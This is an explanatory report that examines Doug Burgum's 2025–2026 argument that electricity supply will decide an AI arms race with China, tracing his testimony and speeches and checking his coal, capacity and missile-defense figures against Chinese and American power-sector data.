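# Doug Burgum's claim that electricity will decide the AI race with China

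## Burgum's office and the argument he made to the Senate in January 2025

Doug Burgum is the United States Secretary of the Interior and chairs the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body that coordinates federal energy policy. Throughout 2025 he argued that the United States is in an "AI arms race" with China and will lose it without more electricity. He treats this competition in artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest with a winner and military consequences. He made most of the argument at his Senate confirmation hearing on January 16, 2025.

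Burgum made his career in software. In *Burgum Nomination* (2025), the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' official transcript of his January 2025 hearing, Burgum says he grew up in a North Dakota town of about 400 people, inherited 160 acres of farmland and staked them on a start-up called Great Plains Software. The company went public in 1997. Microsoft bought it in 2001, and Burgum stayed on to run the Microsoft division that grew out of it. North Dakotans elected him governor in 2016 and 2020. He ran for president, dropped out, endorsed Donald Trump, and became Interior Secretary in February 2025.

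### What his two posts let him do

By Burgum's figures, the Interior Department controls close to 500 million acres of land, 700 million acres of underground minerals and more than two billion acres offshore. Companies need its permission to mine coal, drill for gas or put up wind turbines there, so an Interior Secretary can speed up or delay a coal mine in Montana or a wind farm off the coast of Maine. The department's Bureau of Reclamation is also the country's second-largest producer of hydroelectric power.

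He has little direct power over the rest of the electricity system. Most American power plants stand on private land, where utilities, investors and state regulators decide what gets built. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the wholesale power markets and the long-distance lines, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. Congress writes the tax credits, which Burgum blames for much of what is wrong with the grid. In written answers after the hearing, he told Senator Ron Wyden that Interior would have no role in carrying out energy tax policy, "much less legislating" it (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Questions for the Record Submitted to the Honorable Doug Burgum*, 2025).

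The council gives Burgum influence over more of the government but little additional authority. Trump created it on February 14, 2025, with *Executive Order 14213* (Trump administration, 2025), which made the Interior Secretary chair and the Energy Secretary vice chair. Its members include the secretaries of State, Defense and the Treasury and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency. They advise the president on permits, on reopening closed power plants and on bringing small nuclear reactors into service. They are also to recommend a national strategy for "energy dominance", the administration's goal of meeting all US energy needs at home and supplying allies as well. Trump did not change any agency's legal powers, and he did not name FERC or the nuclear regulator as members. Burgum, who argues that electricity is a matter of national security, did get a standing seat on the National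 Security Council. In spring 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported that he had also put the AI race on the energy council's agenda.

### Capacity, energy and baseload

Two quantities are easy to confuse in this debate. Capacity is the most power a plant can deliver at one moment, in gigawatts (GW). Energy is what it produces over a period, in terawatt-hours (TWh). A 1 GW plant running flat out for all 8,760 hours of a year would generate 8.76 TWh. No plant manages that, and the share it does manage is its capacity factor:

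$$\text{capacity factor} = \frac{\text{energy generated in a year}}{\text{capacity} \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours}}$$

American nuclear plants run at around 90 percent of capacity, so 1 GW of nuclear capacity yields about 7.9 TWh a year. A wind farm of the same capacity running at 35 percent yields about 3.1 TWh. Comparing countries by capacity alone therefore overstates the relative output of the one that builds more wind and solar.

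Burgum distinguishes between baseload and intermittent power. Engineers use "baseload" for the level of demand that is always present. Burgum uses it for the plants that can serve that demand around the clock, chiefly coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric. Intermittent power depends on the weather or the time of day, and in practice he means wind and solar. The distinction concerns timing, which a yearly total doesn't show. A wind farm can produce plenty of energy over a year and still produce nothing on a windless January evening.

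These terms all bear on AI because it needs a large and steady supply of power. Developers train a large model on tens of thousands of specialized chips that run for weeks or months, then use more chips to answer users' requests. One chip can draw about a kilowatt, roughly as much as a small electric heater, so a site with 100,000 of them can need about 100 megawatts (a tenth of a gigawatt), not counting cooling. The chips are expensive and soon out of date, so owners run them day and night. David Turk (2025), in *One Page Summary of David M. Turk Testimony*, told a House committee that data centers of all kinds used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023 and could use as much as 12 percent by 2028.

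### What Burgum told the senators

The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources questioned Burgum for about three hours, much of it on grizzly bears, housing and the Colorado River. AI first came up in an answer about coal. Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, complained that the Biden administration had been slow to finish permits for three coal mines in his state, one of which supplies the Colstrip power plant. He asked Burgum to finish the permits before more miners lost their jobs. Burgum replied that they were part of a larger crisis, a national shortage of electricity and especially of baseload. "Without baseload, we are going to lose the AI arms race to China," he said, adding that losing it would directly affect national security.

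Jim Justice, a West Virginia Republican, then asked about slow permitting in general, and Burgum explained why he connects power with AI. He said the country needs electricity for manufacturing, and "AI is manufacturing intelligence." If Americans do not manufacture more intelligence than their adversaries, he said, "that affects every job, every company, and every industry." He warned that the grid was "at the brink" and that prices could soar within months.

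New power plants wait in a queue for permission to connect to the grid, in some places for seven years or longer. Burgum also told Justice, and repeated later in the hearing, that 95 percent of what was in the queue was intermittent and only 5 percent baseload. He took this as proof that subsidies had put the grid out of balance. The figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the queue lists what developers would like to build, and many of them drop out before construction. It also leaves out every plant already running, which is where most American baseload is.

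Burgum gave the fullest version of his argument when John Hoeven, a North Dakota Republican and an old friend, asked how the new energy council would work. Burgum said that the AI revolution would arrive during Trump's term, with "generalized intelligence that we can manufacture", and that it would change how the country competes with every other power. He said that in early 2023 China had been issuing permits for coal plants at a rate of more than two a week, and that it would generate more power than the United States and use it to produce more AI. If Americans did not get enough electricity, he warned, "this could be how we lose the cold war". The coal figure counts permits, which are issued before construction and often years before a plant supplies any power, and Burgum gave no comparable American figure.

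### The argument in five steps

Burgum never recited his case from beginning to end. Put in order, the answers come to this:

1. AI turns electricity into intelligence. This is the manufacturing comparison he made to Justice, and it treats power as the input that sets how much AI a country can produce. He did not discuss the supply of advanced chips.
2. More intelligence brings economic and military advantage. Burgum told Justice about the jobs and industries, and Daines about national security. He described no particular weapon or military use.
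3. The United States and China are in a contest that one of them wins. He spoke of an arms race and a cold war, but did not say what winning would consist of or how anyone would know it had happened.
4. The United States is short of power, above all baseload, while China builds fast. Here he did offer numbers: the queue and the Chinese permits.
5. So the United States must keep and build baseload, and clear away the obstacles to it. By obstacles he mostly meant slow permits and tax credits that favor wind and solar.

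Burgum's argument depends on the word "baseload." If the first three steps are true and the country is short of electricity, that is a case for more electricity from any source that can deliver it in time, including solar farms and batteries. It supports Montana coal permits only if the shortage is of round-the-clock plants in particular and nothing else can do their job soon enough. The Democrats and the independent who pressed him hardest on energy challenged that part of the argument or raised the harm to the climate. None of them asked whether there was an AI race, or whether electricity would decide it.

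### Hirono on climate, King on wind

Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, challenged Burgum's claim that energy dominance would help end wars abroad. She cited two former defense secretaries, James Mattis and Chuck Hagel, who had described climate change as a source of instability and a "threat multiplier", and asked whether he knew that burning more fossil fuel could cause wars. Burgum said he did not know of that testimony. He said the worry about fossil fuels was their emissions, and that carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide so it can be stored underground, could eliminate the harmful ones. Hirono called his position "troubling".

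In his reply, Burgum granted that emissions matter but relied entirely on carbon capture to address them. Brown, McDermott and Dura (2025), in their Associated Press report on the hearing, *Trump’s interior secretary pick Doug Burgum says U.S. needs to make more*, noted that skeptics consider the technology untested at scale. Carbon capture also uses some of a power plant's output, which is a drawback when power is short. Burgum argued to other senators that restricting American production only moves it to countries that produce less cleanly. In support, he told Justice that the United States was the only nation to have cut its carbon dioxide emissions over the past 20 years. That is wrong, since Britain, Germany and Japan, among others, cut theirs too. Later he called defeat in the AI race a bigger "existential threat" than climate change, as E&E News reported in *Burgum*.

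Angus King, a Maine independent who had developed both baseload and renewable projects, challenged Burgum with his own record as governor, when North Dakota got 36 percent of its electricity from wind. King asked whether he would persuade Trump that wind power "is not all bad." Burgum answered that the country needed every source but had shifted too far toward intermittent ones, and that "the thing we are short of most right now is baseload." In the transcript, he neither agrees nor refuses to make the case to Trump, though Brown and colleagues reported his answer as a refusal.

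King returned to the subject in the second round. "I don't want the word baseload to be code for no renewables," he said, and Burgum assured him that it was not. King then asked why a grid with that much wind could not work elsewhere if it worked in North Dakota. Burgum replied that the grid there was "super-stressed". He said that one day the wind blows so hard that it pushes the baseload plants out of production, and the next day it is 20 below with no wind and those plants have to start up again. Both men had a point, since King's 36 percent is a yearly average of energy and Burgum was talking about capacity on the worst day. But North Dakota is a poor test of either argument, because it belongs to two large regional grids and, as Burgum himself said, exports most of its wind power, so plants in other states can help cover its calm days.

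Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, asked whether renewables with batteries counted as baseload, and King asked much the same. Burgum said yes both times, but objected that grid-scale storage was still some years off and cost much more, and that batteries improve by only about two percent a year. King responded by citing a project in Maine, an 85-megawatt iron-based battery designed to run for 100 hours. Burgum was too pessimistic, at least about short gaps in supply, because California and Texas already had several gigawatts of grid batteries in service when he spoke. Most of those run for only a few hours, though, which is enough to cover an evening but not a windless week. Burgum's concession matters more than the disagreement over timing. If renewables with enough storage count as baseload, the case for coal and gas is about the next several years, and it weakens as batteries get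 cheaper.

Trump would decide how far "all of the above" extended to wind, and on January 7 he had promised a policy under which nobody would build windmills. Cortez Masto and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, each asked Burgum in writing what he would do about that promise. In his replies to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, he gave both the same paragraph, which said that generative AI was driving up the need for electricity, that a reliable grid required baseload, and that he would follow the law and the president's directives.

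### The national energy emergency

Cantwell had also asked about Trump's plan to declare an energy emergency while American oil and gas production was at a record high. Burgum wrote that demand was unprecedented and that he could not speculate about what the president would do. Trump declared the emergency on January 20, his first day in office, before the Senate had confirmed Burgum.

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14156* (2025) has much in common with Burgum's fourth and fifth steps. Trump blamed his predecessor for "a precariously inadequate and intermittent energy supply" and an unreliable grid, and told agencies to use any lawful emergency powers they had to speed up energy projects, including on federal land. He defined energy as oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, hydropower and critical minerals, leaving out wind and solar. Four days earlier, Burgum had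 told King that the country needed all forms of electricity.

Several of the tasks fell to Interior. Its Fish and Wildlife Service had to be ready for emergency consultations on endangered species, and the secretary had to convene, at least quarterly, the committee that can exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act. The Washington Examiner's *Losing AI race to China is a bigger threat than global warming* describes the emergency procedures the department introduced that spring to approve fossil fuel and mining projects faster. Trump has since extended the emergency for a second year in the Federal Register notice *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (2026).

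Burgum later said that AI was a large part of the reason for the declaration. Trump's order mentions neither AI nor China by name. It focuses on high prices, hostile foreign actors and the policies of the Northeast and the West Coast. The closest it comes to Burgum's account is one sentence about the demand for energy "to power the next generation of technology". Less than four weeks later, in the order that set up Burgum's council, Trump listed leading the world in AI among the reasons to expand energy production.

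## How the claim developed from March to December 2025

While he was still governor of North Dakota, Burgum warned that without a lead in AI "we will lose cold wars, we'll lose hot wars", a remark quoted in The American Spectator's *Powering AI*. In January he added electricity to the argument. From March on he made this argument to oil executives, technology investors, congressional committees and a foreign-policy think tank. He consistently described an arms race with China and an American shortage of baseload power, with Chinese coal as his main evidence. But his claims became stronger as the year went on, and by October he was describing the AI race and the race to generate electricity as the same race.

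### March: CERAWeek and "94 Denvers"

On March 12 Burgum spoke at CERAWeek, an annual energy conference in Houston. Investors had begun to doubt that AI would need so much power, because in January the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released a chatbot that reportedly used a fraction of the electricity of its American rivals. Executives at the conference dismissed these doubts, according to The Star's *Energy bosses shrug off DeepSeek to focus on powering AI boom* (2025). Burgum told them that having electricity was "the only way we win the AI arms race", and that China was moving at a speed that suggested "a serious cyberwar". "Cyberwar" is a poor fit, since it means attacks on computers and he was talking about how fast China builds.

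AI was only part of the speech. Burgum also said that drilling, mining and grazing on federal land could help pay down the national debt, according to E&E News' *Burgum says public lands are ‘national assets’*. But he later said he had been struck by the arrival at the conference of the five biggest American technology companies, which had about $300 billion to invest and had come as customers. "These guys aren't here trying to sell you software," he recalled telling the energy executives.

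A week later, on March 19, he joined Trump at the White House for a meeting with oil and gas companies. Anchondo (2025), in *Trump officials look to speed up permits after oil and gas meeting*, quotes him telling reporters afterwards that China had been adding baseload while the United States shut it down, and that this was "a real existential threat to our country". At a Breitbart event the same day, he said China had added 94.5 GW of coal power, a figure he would rely on for the rest of the year. He called this "94 Denvers", counting Denver as one gigawatt, and repeated his January line about two coal plants a week. The 94.5 GW matches the capacity of the coal plants China started building in 2024, but Burgum spoke as if they were already running.

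### April and May: the race ranked above climate change

On April 25 Burgum told Semafor's World Economy Summit, a gathering of business leaders and officials in Washington, that Britain, Germany and the United States had all based their energy policy on the premise that the biggest existential threat was "a degree of temperature change in 2100". He said the real threats were "getting a nuclear weapon", as the Washington Examiner quotes him, and losing the AI race to China. He almost certainly meant Iran getting a nuclear weapon, because he named Iran when he described the same two threats to a House appropriations hearing on May 20. He told the hearing that the country would have "plenty of time" for climate change if it dealt with those two, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Interior Secretary Downplays the Risks of Climate Change* (2025).

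This ranking was new, and Burgum explained it in a podcast interview released between the two events, saying that innovation will solve climate change and that innovation needs electricity. His argument relies on technology that nobody has built yet. It also assumes that waiting does little harm, although much of the carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime will stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

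At the end of April, Burgum spoke at the Hill and Valley Forum, a gathering of technology executives and politicians on Capitol Hill. Other speakers included Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Alex Karp of the defense software company Palantir, according to Fortune. In the recording that the forum's podcast released as *Doug Burgum, Secretary of the U.S. Department of the Interior* (2025), Burgum spent about seven of his 23 minutes comparing American electricity with China's expansion. He said the government knew it was in a "huge, precarious position relative to China". The Washington Times summarized his view that week as being that the United States had an advantage in technology while "China is winning on electricity."

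He also used the race to argue for a policy that would outlast the administration. He proposed "sovereign risk insurance", under which the government would compensate investors in fossil fuels or mining if a future president canceled their projects. Such insurance normally protects companies working in unstable foreign countries, but Burgum said he wanted it for protection "against our own."

### The All-In interview: missile defense and the fleet

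Burgum gave his longest account of the claim that spring in an interview with David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and a host of the technology podcast *All-In*, at a gas export terminal in Louisiana. The Singju Post (2025) published a transcript when the interview came out on May 7. Friedberg agreed with him on nearly everything and made the most dramatic forecast himself. He said that American generating capacity would grow from one terawatt (1,000 GW) to two by 2040, while China's would grow from three to eight, so that China would add "5 Americas". Burgum responded only by praising Friedberg for understanding the scale of the problem.

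For his own comparison, Burgum again used the 94.5 GW of coal, this time adding that it came to "a New York and a California worth of electricity" in one year. He didn't say whether he meant those states' power plants or their demand. He also called the AI race "really driven by access to electricity" and said it was the thing that kept him awake at night.

He named several military uses of AI here, whereas in January he had named no weapons. He said that without enough electricity to win the race, "we lose the defense battle." He said the country would need AI for the Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, and for defense against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course. It would also need AI to protect the Navy's ships from being "wiped out in the first hour of a conflict".

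Those military uses are plausible, since a missile at that speed leaves people little time to decide. But Burgum doesn't explain how an electricity shortage would prevent them. Much of the software that guides an interceptor has to run on the ship or at the launch site, because a delay or a broken connection could be fatal. Developing that software may well take large data centers, but the armed forces would need only part of the country's computing power, and the government could give them priority in a shortage. To show that the military would lack the computing power it needs, Burgum would have to show either that the shortage was extreme or that military AI depends on the size of the whole commercial industry. He could argue the second, because the Pentagon buys AI from commercial companies, but he doesn't.

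### May 21: "control the world"

Burgum made his largest claim about the stakes two weeks later, at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. "Whoever controls the manufacture of intelligence is going to control the world," he said, adding that the next five years would determine the next fifty. Wegmann, who reported the remarks in the RealClearPolitics article *Doug Burgum Warns Whoever Wins AI Race 'Controls The World'*, compares the claim with Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI would rule the world.

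The speech did contain something like a mechanism, building on his January comparison of AI with manufacturing. Burgum said the best programmers or lawyers could "clone themselves" by training models that do the work of thousands. If so, a country with more data centers would have more skilled labor of every kind, and its lead would extend across the whole economy. But this argument supports only a large advantage. A country can be far richer than its rivals without controlling them, and he gave no reason why the second-place country could not catch up in year six. He was also loose with numbers. He said one data center would need as much power as ten Denvers, which is 10 GW by his own conversion and far more than any single site used at the time.

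His written testimony to Senate appropriators, also dated May 21, was more careful. In *Statement of Secretary Doug Burgum*, Burgum (2025) wrote that Communist Party leaders know the race will go to the country with "the best technology and most electricity". He wrote that the United States held "a slight lead in our AI software" but had to catch up on baseload. This is the most defensible version of the claim he made all year, because it makes electricity one of two requirements. But it leaves unclear who would win if one country had the better technology and the other had more power, as he believed was happening.

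### June and July: coal, hydropower and the next two years

At a House budget hearing on June 12, Democrats focused on the race for clean energy rather than AI. Dave Min of California argued that China saw clean energy as the growth industry of the century, and that the administration was surrendering the market by ending tax credits. Burgum answered that most of China's electricity came from coal. C-SPAN's *Interior Secretary Burgum Testifies on 2026 Budget Request* (2025) shows that when Mike Collins, a Georgia Republican, asked him about the coal industry, he put China's coal figure at 94 GW and added "a bunch of hydro". He said China was building "all of the above", not just renewables.

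That describes China more fairly than the coal figure alone, but it is hard to reconcile with Burgum's own policy. Later in the same hearing, Nydia Velázquez, a New York Democrat, asked whether offshore wind was a legitimate part of the energy dominance agenda. Burgum said, "It is not," though he had told senators in January that the country needed every source of energy.

In July Burgum and Energy Secretary Chris Wright appeared at "Winning the AI Race", a Washington event that the *All-In* hosts organized with the Hill and Valley Forum. Friedberg had raised his forecast by then and said China was adding "an America" every eighteen months, though his own numbers, which he repeated, imply one every three years. Burgum did not correct him. According to Speak's *Winning the AI Race Part 4*, an automated transcript, he replied that the challenge was huge, repeated the 94 GW figure and said of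 the United States, "We can lead in technology, but we haven't been leading on electric production." He also predicted that the United States would win and said historians would credit Trump.

Burgum now spoke of a shorter period than he had in May, when he said five years would decide the next fifty. He said that nuclear power was "not the thing we need in the next twenty four months" and that the "near term race" depended on natural gas and on keeping old plants open. One of the hosts, who was planning a one-gigawatt data center in Arizona, objected that gas turbines were very hard to get. Burgum said that his council was mapping the shortages and pressing manufacturers to make more, because some of them didn't believe the demand was real. He didn't estimate when the extra turbines would arrive, though his two-year deadline depended on it.

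### Gastech and the Interior Department's reply

On September 10, Burgum again ranked the AI race above climate change, this time at Gastech, a natural gas trade conference in Milan. "What's going to save the planet is winning the AI arms race," he told reporters, according to E&E News. He said he worried about rising temperatures for the sake of the next generation, "but that's all solvable." He had first made the ranking almost five months earlier, but it now drew wider attention.

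In Milan he made a newer argument, that trillions of dollars of investment would go to places with cheap electricity (Energy Connects, *United States wants to win the AI race with affordable, reliable energy*, 2025). This argument is stronger than the military one because it doesn't depend on there being a single winner. Companies choose sites partly by the price and availability of power, and a country with expensive electricity could lose data centers to several others. By this argument, though, the United States is competing with Canada and the Persian Gulf states as well as China.

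Reporters from E&E News asked the Interior Department how the race posed an existential threat to people, and why the administration was canceling clean energy projects if new power was the key to winning. Aubrie Spady, a spokesperson, answered neither question. She called them "sensational and ill-informed" and wrote that winning was critical "for generations to come". She added that anyone who could not understand why it mattered "probably shouldn't be reporting on this issue." The first question deserved an answer because Burgum had by then called both the gap in power-plant construction and defeat in the AI race an "existential threat", without describing how either would cause the country to cease to exist.

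### October: "an electricity-generation arms race"

On October 24, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank known for its hard line on Iran and China, interviewed Burgum to launch an energy program. The interviewer, Richard Goldberg, who had helped set up Burgum's energy council and worked for him until August, didn't challenge the argument. In the transcript, FDD's *Powering U.S. Energy Dominance with Secretary of the Interior Doug Burgum* (2025), Burgum gives the Chinese coal figure as 93 GW, close enough to the earlier figures that he was probably rounding from memory. He also said that China had more than 25 nuclear projects under construction, while the United States had built about two in 30 years.

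Burgum asked the audience to stop saying "data centers". An ordinary data center processes a purchase or an insurance claim, he said, while an "AI factory" turns electricity into intelligence that anyone can use for anything. He had made the same request in July, when he credited the term to Nvidia's Huang. The distinction is useful, but it also suits the companies that sell the machinery, because a factory sounds like something a country needs more of.

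In October Burgum made the strongest version of his claim, that "the A.I. arms race is actually an electricity-generation arms race." In January he had said the country could not win without baseload power, and in May he had listed electricity alongside technology. Taken literally, the October version makes electricity the only factor, so China, which generates far more power, should already be winning. Burgum can't have meant quite that, since he had spent the spring saying that the United States was ahead in technology. But he had also become gloomier about the American position, now saying that AI was driving modern warfare and that "the U.S. has been behind on that."

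His treatment of batteries also changed. In January he agreed with two senators that renewables with storage could count as baseload. In October he repeated his 95 percent figure for the grid queue, but this time he listed "wind, solar, and batteries" and called them all intermittent. Batteries run out, but they don't depend on the weather as wind and solar do. Burgum also objected that solar panels and batteries tie the country to Chinese suppliers, an argument that doesn't depend on whether batteries are intermittent.

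Household bills became a larger part of Burgum's argument. He predicted that the 2026 midterm elections would be decided by the "affordability of electricity", not carbon dioxide, and he promised both lower prices and enough power for the AI race. Those aims can conflict, because large new customers push prices up when supply is short. His answer was to let technology companies build their own plants, either off the grid or with surplus power to sell to it. That could work where the companies add more power than they use, but it helps households less if the companies compete with utilities for scarce turbines.

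### The Israeli missile example

Burgum told the FDD audience that Israel had shot down "498 out of 500 incoming missiles" a year earlier, as an example of what AI does in war. No Iranian attack matches those figures. In April 2024 Iran launched just over 300 drones and missiles, more than half of them drones, and Israel reported that it and its allies had stopped 99 percent. On October 1, 2024, the attack closest to Burgum's date, Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles and dozens got through, many of them landing at an Israeli air base. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles during the twelve-day war of June 2025, and Israel's military claimed to have intercepted about 86 percent. Burgum seems to have combined the number of missiles from 2025 with the success rate from April 2024.

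He added that Americans had only read about the interceptions in the paper. In fact, American forces shot down dozens of the drones and several of the missiles in April 2024, and British, French and Jordanian forces also helped.

The example would not prove much even with the right numbers. Israel's defenses do use software to predict where a missile will land and decide whether to fire at it. But Israel put its first Arrow interceptors into service in 2000 and Iron Dome in 2011, long before anyone built gigawatt data centers for AI. Such a defense is limited mostly by the supply of interceptors and radars. Newer AI may improve it, and Burgum could have argued that, but this success did not depend on abundant electricity.

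### Dangers from AI itself

Burgum calls losing to China an existential threat. Researchers who use that phrase about AI usually mean that people could lose control of very capable systems, or use them to build weapons that kill on a vast scale. In the May testimony, the July appearance and the October interview, Burgum discusses no danger from AI systems themselves, whether American or Chinese. In his other remarks, he comes closest when he warns at the America First Policy Institute that "you do not want to be getting your data from a Chinese data center", but that concerns who owns the data center.

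He doesn't treat lost jobs as a danger either. When a host asked in July how AI would affect employment, Burgum predicted "an explosion in jobs in the trades", with starting pay of $120,000 in North Dakota. He had told the May audience that one lawyer's AI copies could do the work of thousands of people, but he didn't mention those people in July. The omission affects the whole argument, because if building powerful AI quickly carries serious risks of its own, a country can win Burgum's race and still be worse off than if both sides had gone slower.

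### The claim in 2026

Burgum kept the claim in 2026 and talked more about what Americans would pay and earn. Around the time of Trump's State of the Union address, he defended a pledge that technology companies would cover the power costs of AI and still spoke of an arms race with China, according to Fox. In another Fox News clip, *US must secure victory in AI race with China, Burgum says*, apparently also from 2026, he responds to Trump's promises of jobs and tax revenue from data centers, and the stake in the race is global economic leadership. Voters were divided over having data centers built near them. At a House budget hearing that spring, Burgum still dismissed renewables as unreliable and expensive, according to E&E News' *Takeaways from Burgum’s Hill appearance*.

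## What power-plant data show about China and the United States

The fourth step of Burgum's argument is that China builds power plants fast while the United States runs short. It rests mostly on one number, the 94.5 GW of Chinese coal power that he cited from March onward. That number comes from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) and Global Energy Monitor, which keeps a worldwide database of power plants. According to CREA's *When coal won't step aside*, China started building that much coal capacity in 2024 but commissioned only 30.5 GW. By treating construction starts as new supply, Burgum overstated the coal power China gained that year about threefold. He also left out the 356 GW of wind and solar that made up most of the capacity China added.

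Burgum's claim about new coal plants in China was more premature than wrong. *Built to peak* (Qin, Shearer and Schaepe, 2026) reports that China commissioned 78 GW of coal plants in 2025, the most in a decade. His other coal figure, two new permits a week, was about right for 2022 and 2023 but is now out of date. *Built for backup, contracted to run* (Qin and Shearer, 2026) finds that China approved only 8.6 GW in the first half of 2026, down 63 percent from a year earlier, while commissioning another 30 GW.

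### How the counts are made

Global Energy Monitor tracks each coal unit through permits, company announcements, news reports and satellite images. It records whether the unit is proposed, permitted, under construction, operating or retired. A unit that gets its permit and starts construction in the same year appears in both categories, so adding permits to construction starts would count some units twice. Both groups favor clean energy and want China to stop building coal plants. That affects their recommendations more than their counts, and Burgum himself relies on the counts.

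Official statistics cover every kind of power, but the two governments count differently. *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), explains that the agency surveys power plants of at least one megawatt and subtracts the electricity they use themselves. China reports gross output and includes rooftop solar. Chinese thermal plants use 5.7 percent of their output themselves, according to Qin and Shearer, so China's total looks three or four percent larger than it would by the American method, which is far too little to change the comparison.

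### Converting the coal figure into energy

Comparing coal with wind and solar requires converting capacity into yearly energy, using each source's capacity factor. Chinese coal plants ran at about 51 percent of capacity over the past decade, according to Qin and colleagues. At that rate, the 94.5 GW that China started would produce 94.5 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.51, or about 422 TWh, a year. The 2025 figures for output and average capacity in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) give capacity factors of about 22 percent for wind and 13 percent for solar.

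| China, 2024 | Capacity (GW) | Capacity factor | Energy per year (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, construction started | 94.5 | 51% | 422 |
| Coal, commissioned | 30.5 | 51% | 136 |
| Solar added | 277 | 13% | 315 |
| Wind added | 79 | 22% | 152 |

Even after this adjustment, the wind and solar that China added in 2024 can produce about 467 TWh a year, more than three times as much as the coal plants it commissioned and more than all the coal plants it started building would produce.

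The same arithmetic can be used to check Burgum's comparisons to Denver. American utilities sold 4,058 TWh in 2025, according to EIA, or an average of about 1.4 kilowatts per person. Denver has about 730,000 residents, so one gigawatt is a fair estimate of the city's average demand, though not of its peak demand or of demand in the much larger metropolitan area. But a one-gigawatt coal plant running half the time supplies only half of the city's average demand. On that basis, the plants China started building could supply about 48 cities the size of Denver, and the plants it commissioned could supply about 16.

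The comparison to "a New York and a California" is more accurate. The two states together use roughly 400 TWh of electricity a year, close to what the 94.5 GW would produce once finished. The plants China commissioned in 2024 would produce a little less than New York alone uses.

### Total generation in both countries

China still has a large lead after the correction. It generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025, and its generation grew by about 485 TWh that year, roughly four times the American increase.

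| Generation (TWh) | China 2024 | China 2025 | US 2024 | US 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels* | 6,372 | 6,327 | ~2,540 | ~2,570 |
| Hydroelectric | 1,426 | 1,462 | ~240 | ~240 |
| Nuclear | 451 | 485 | ~780 | ~790 |
| Wind | 997 | 1,128 | ~450 | 464 |
| Solar | 839 | 1,173 | ~220 | 296 |
| **Total** | **~10,090** | **10,575** | **~4,300** | **4,429** |

*China's figure is for all thermal plants, including some that burn biomass. The US total includes small sources not listed and leaves out small-scale solar, which produced another 93 TWh in 2025.*

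The United States leads China only in the table's nuclear row. Fossil generation fell slightly in China and rose slightly in the United States, where coal output grew by 13 percent and gas output fell by about 3 percent, according to pv magazine (2026).

China's lead looks even larger in new capacity. China added 543 GW in 2025 according to Mercom India's *China Installed 1.2 TW of Solar, 650 GW of Wind Capacity* (2026), or 550 GW according to the Chinese power industry's annual report, reproduced in Zhitongcaijing's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026). The Chinese wind and solar figures for that year come from pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026), and most of the American figures come from EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

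| Capacity added (GW) | China 2024 | China 2025 | US 2024 | US 2025 | US 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 277 | 315 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 43.4 |
| Wind | 79 | 119 | ~5 | ~5.5 | 11.8 |
| Coal | 30.5 | 78 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other plants | ~50 | ~40 | ~2 | ~5 | ~7 |
| Batteries | ~42 | 66 | ~10 | 15 | 24 |

These figures somewhat overstate China's lead. China added twelve times as much solar capacity as the United States in 2025, but American solar farms run at about 25 percent of capacity, nearly double the Chinese rate, so China's lead in added solar generation was closer to sixfold.

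China has also been building more slowly in 2026. By the end of October it had 1,330 GW of solar and 710 GW of wind, according to Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). That implies about 130 GW of new solar in ten months, roughly half as much as in the same months of 2025. The United States added 62.3 GW of renewables and storage in the year, according to Neacșu's *Energia regenerabilă și stocarea în baterii au adăugat 62,3 GW în SUA* (2026). American gas plants generated a summer record of 722 TWh from June to September, 4 percent more than a year earlier, while renewable output rose 13 percent to 380 TWh (EconoTimes' *US natural gas power generation hits summer record, EIA says* (2026)). Renewables therefore contributed more of the summer's growth than gas did.

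Burgum could have made a stronger case about how fast China is building power plants if he had used the correct numbers, but those numbers would also have made China a poor example to cite in favor of coal.

### Why new coal plants need not mean more coal power

In 2025 China commissioned 78 GW of coal plants but generated about one percent less electricity from coal than in 2024. Output fell even though the coal fleet grew because coal mostly meets the demand that cleaner sources don't, and new wind and solar output covered nearly all of that year's growth in demand. Carbon Brief's *Why China is still building new coal* (2025) reports no correlation between the coal capacity China adds in a year and the change in its coal output.

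China kept building coal plants because power shortages between 2020 and 2022 led provincial governments to approve them as insurance against further blackouts. Carbon Brief argues that rigid grid management was a bigger cause of the shortages than a lack of plants, since some provinces kept exporting electricity while their own customers went without. Coal mining companies also wanted new customers and financed many of the projects.

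China's coal power output rose again in the first half of 2026, by 3.4 percent. The average plant ran for 1,998 hours in those six months, 3 percent less than a year earlier, so the increase came from having more plants. Qin and Shearer partly blame rules that require coal generators to contract in advance for 60 to 70 percent of the previous year's deliveries. These contracts can keep a coal plant running while nearby wind and solar farms shut off. Even so, coal's share of Chinese electricity fell to 49.7 percent, the first time it had dropped below half in the first six months of a year.

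China's idle coal capacity gives it spare power for days when demand is high or wind and solar output is low. Chinese demand peaked at 1,508 GW in the summer of 2025. The country's thermal, hydroelectric and nuclear plants, which don't depend on the day's weather, had a combined capacity of about 2,050 GW at the end of that year, 36 percent more than the peak. American demand peaked at about 759 GW in July 2025, and the country's gas, coal, nuclear and hydroelectric plants had a capacity of about 860 GW, 13 percent more than the peak. Both margins are rough, since some plants are always down for repairs and power cannot move freely across either country. But the difference supports Burgum's claim that the United States is shorter of dependable power than China.

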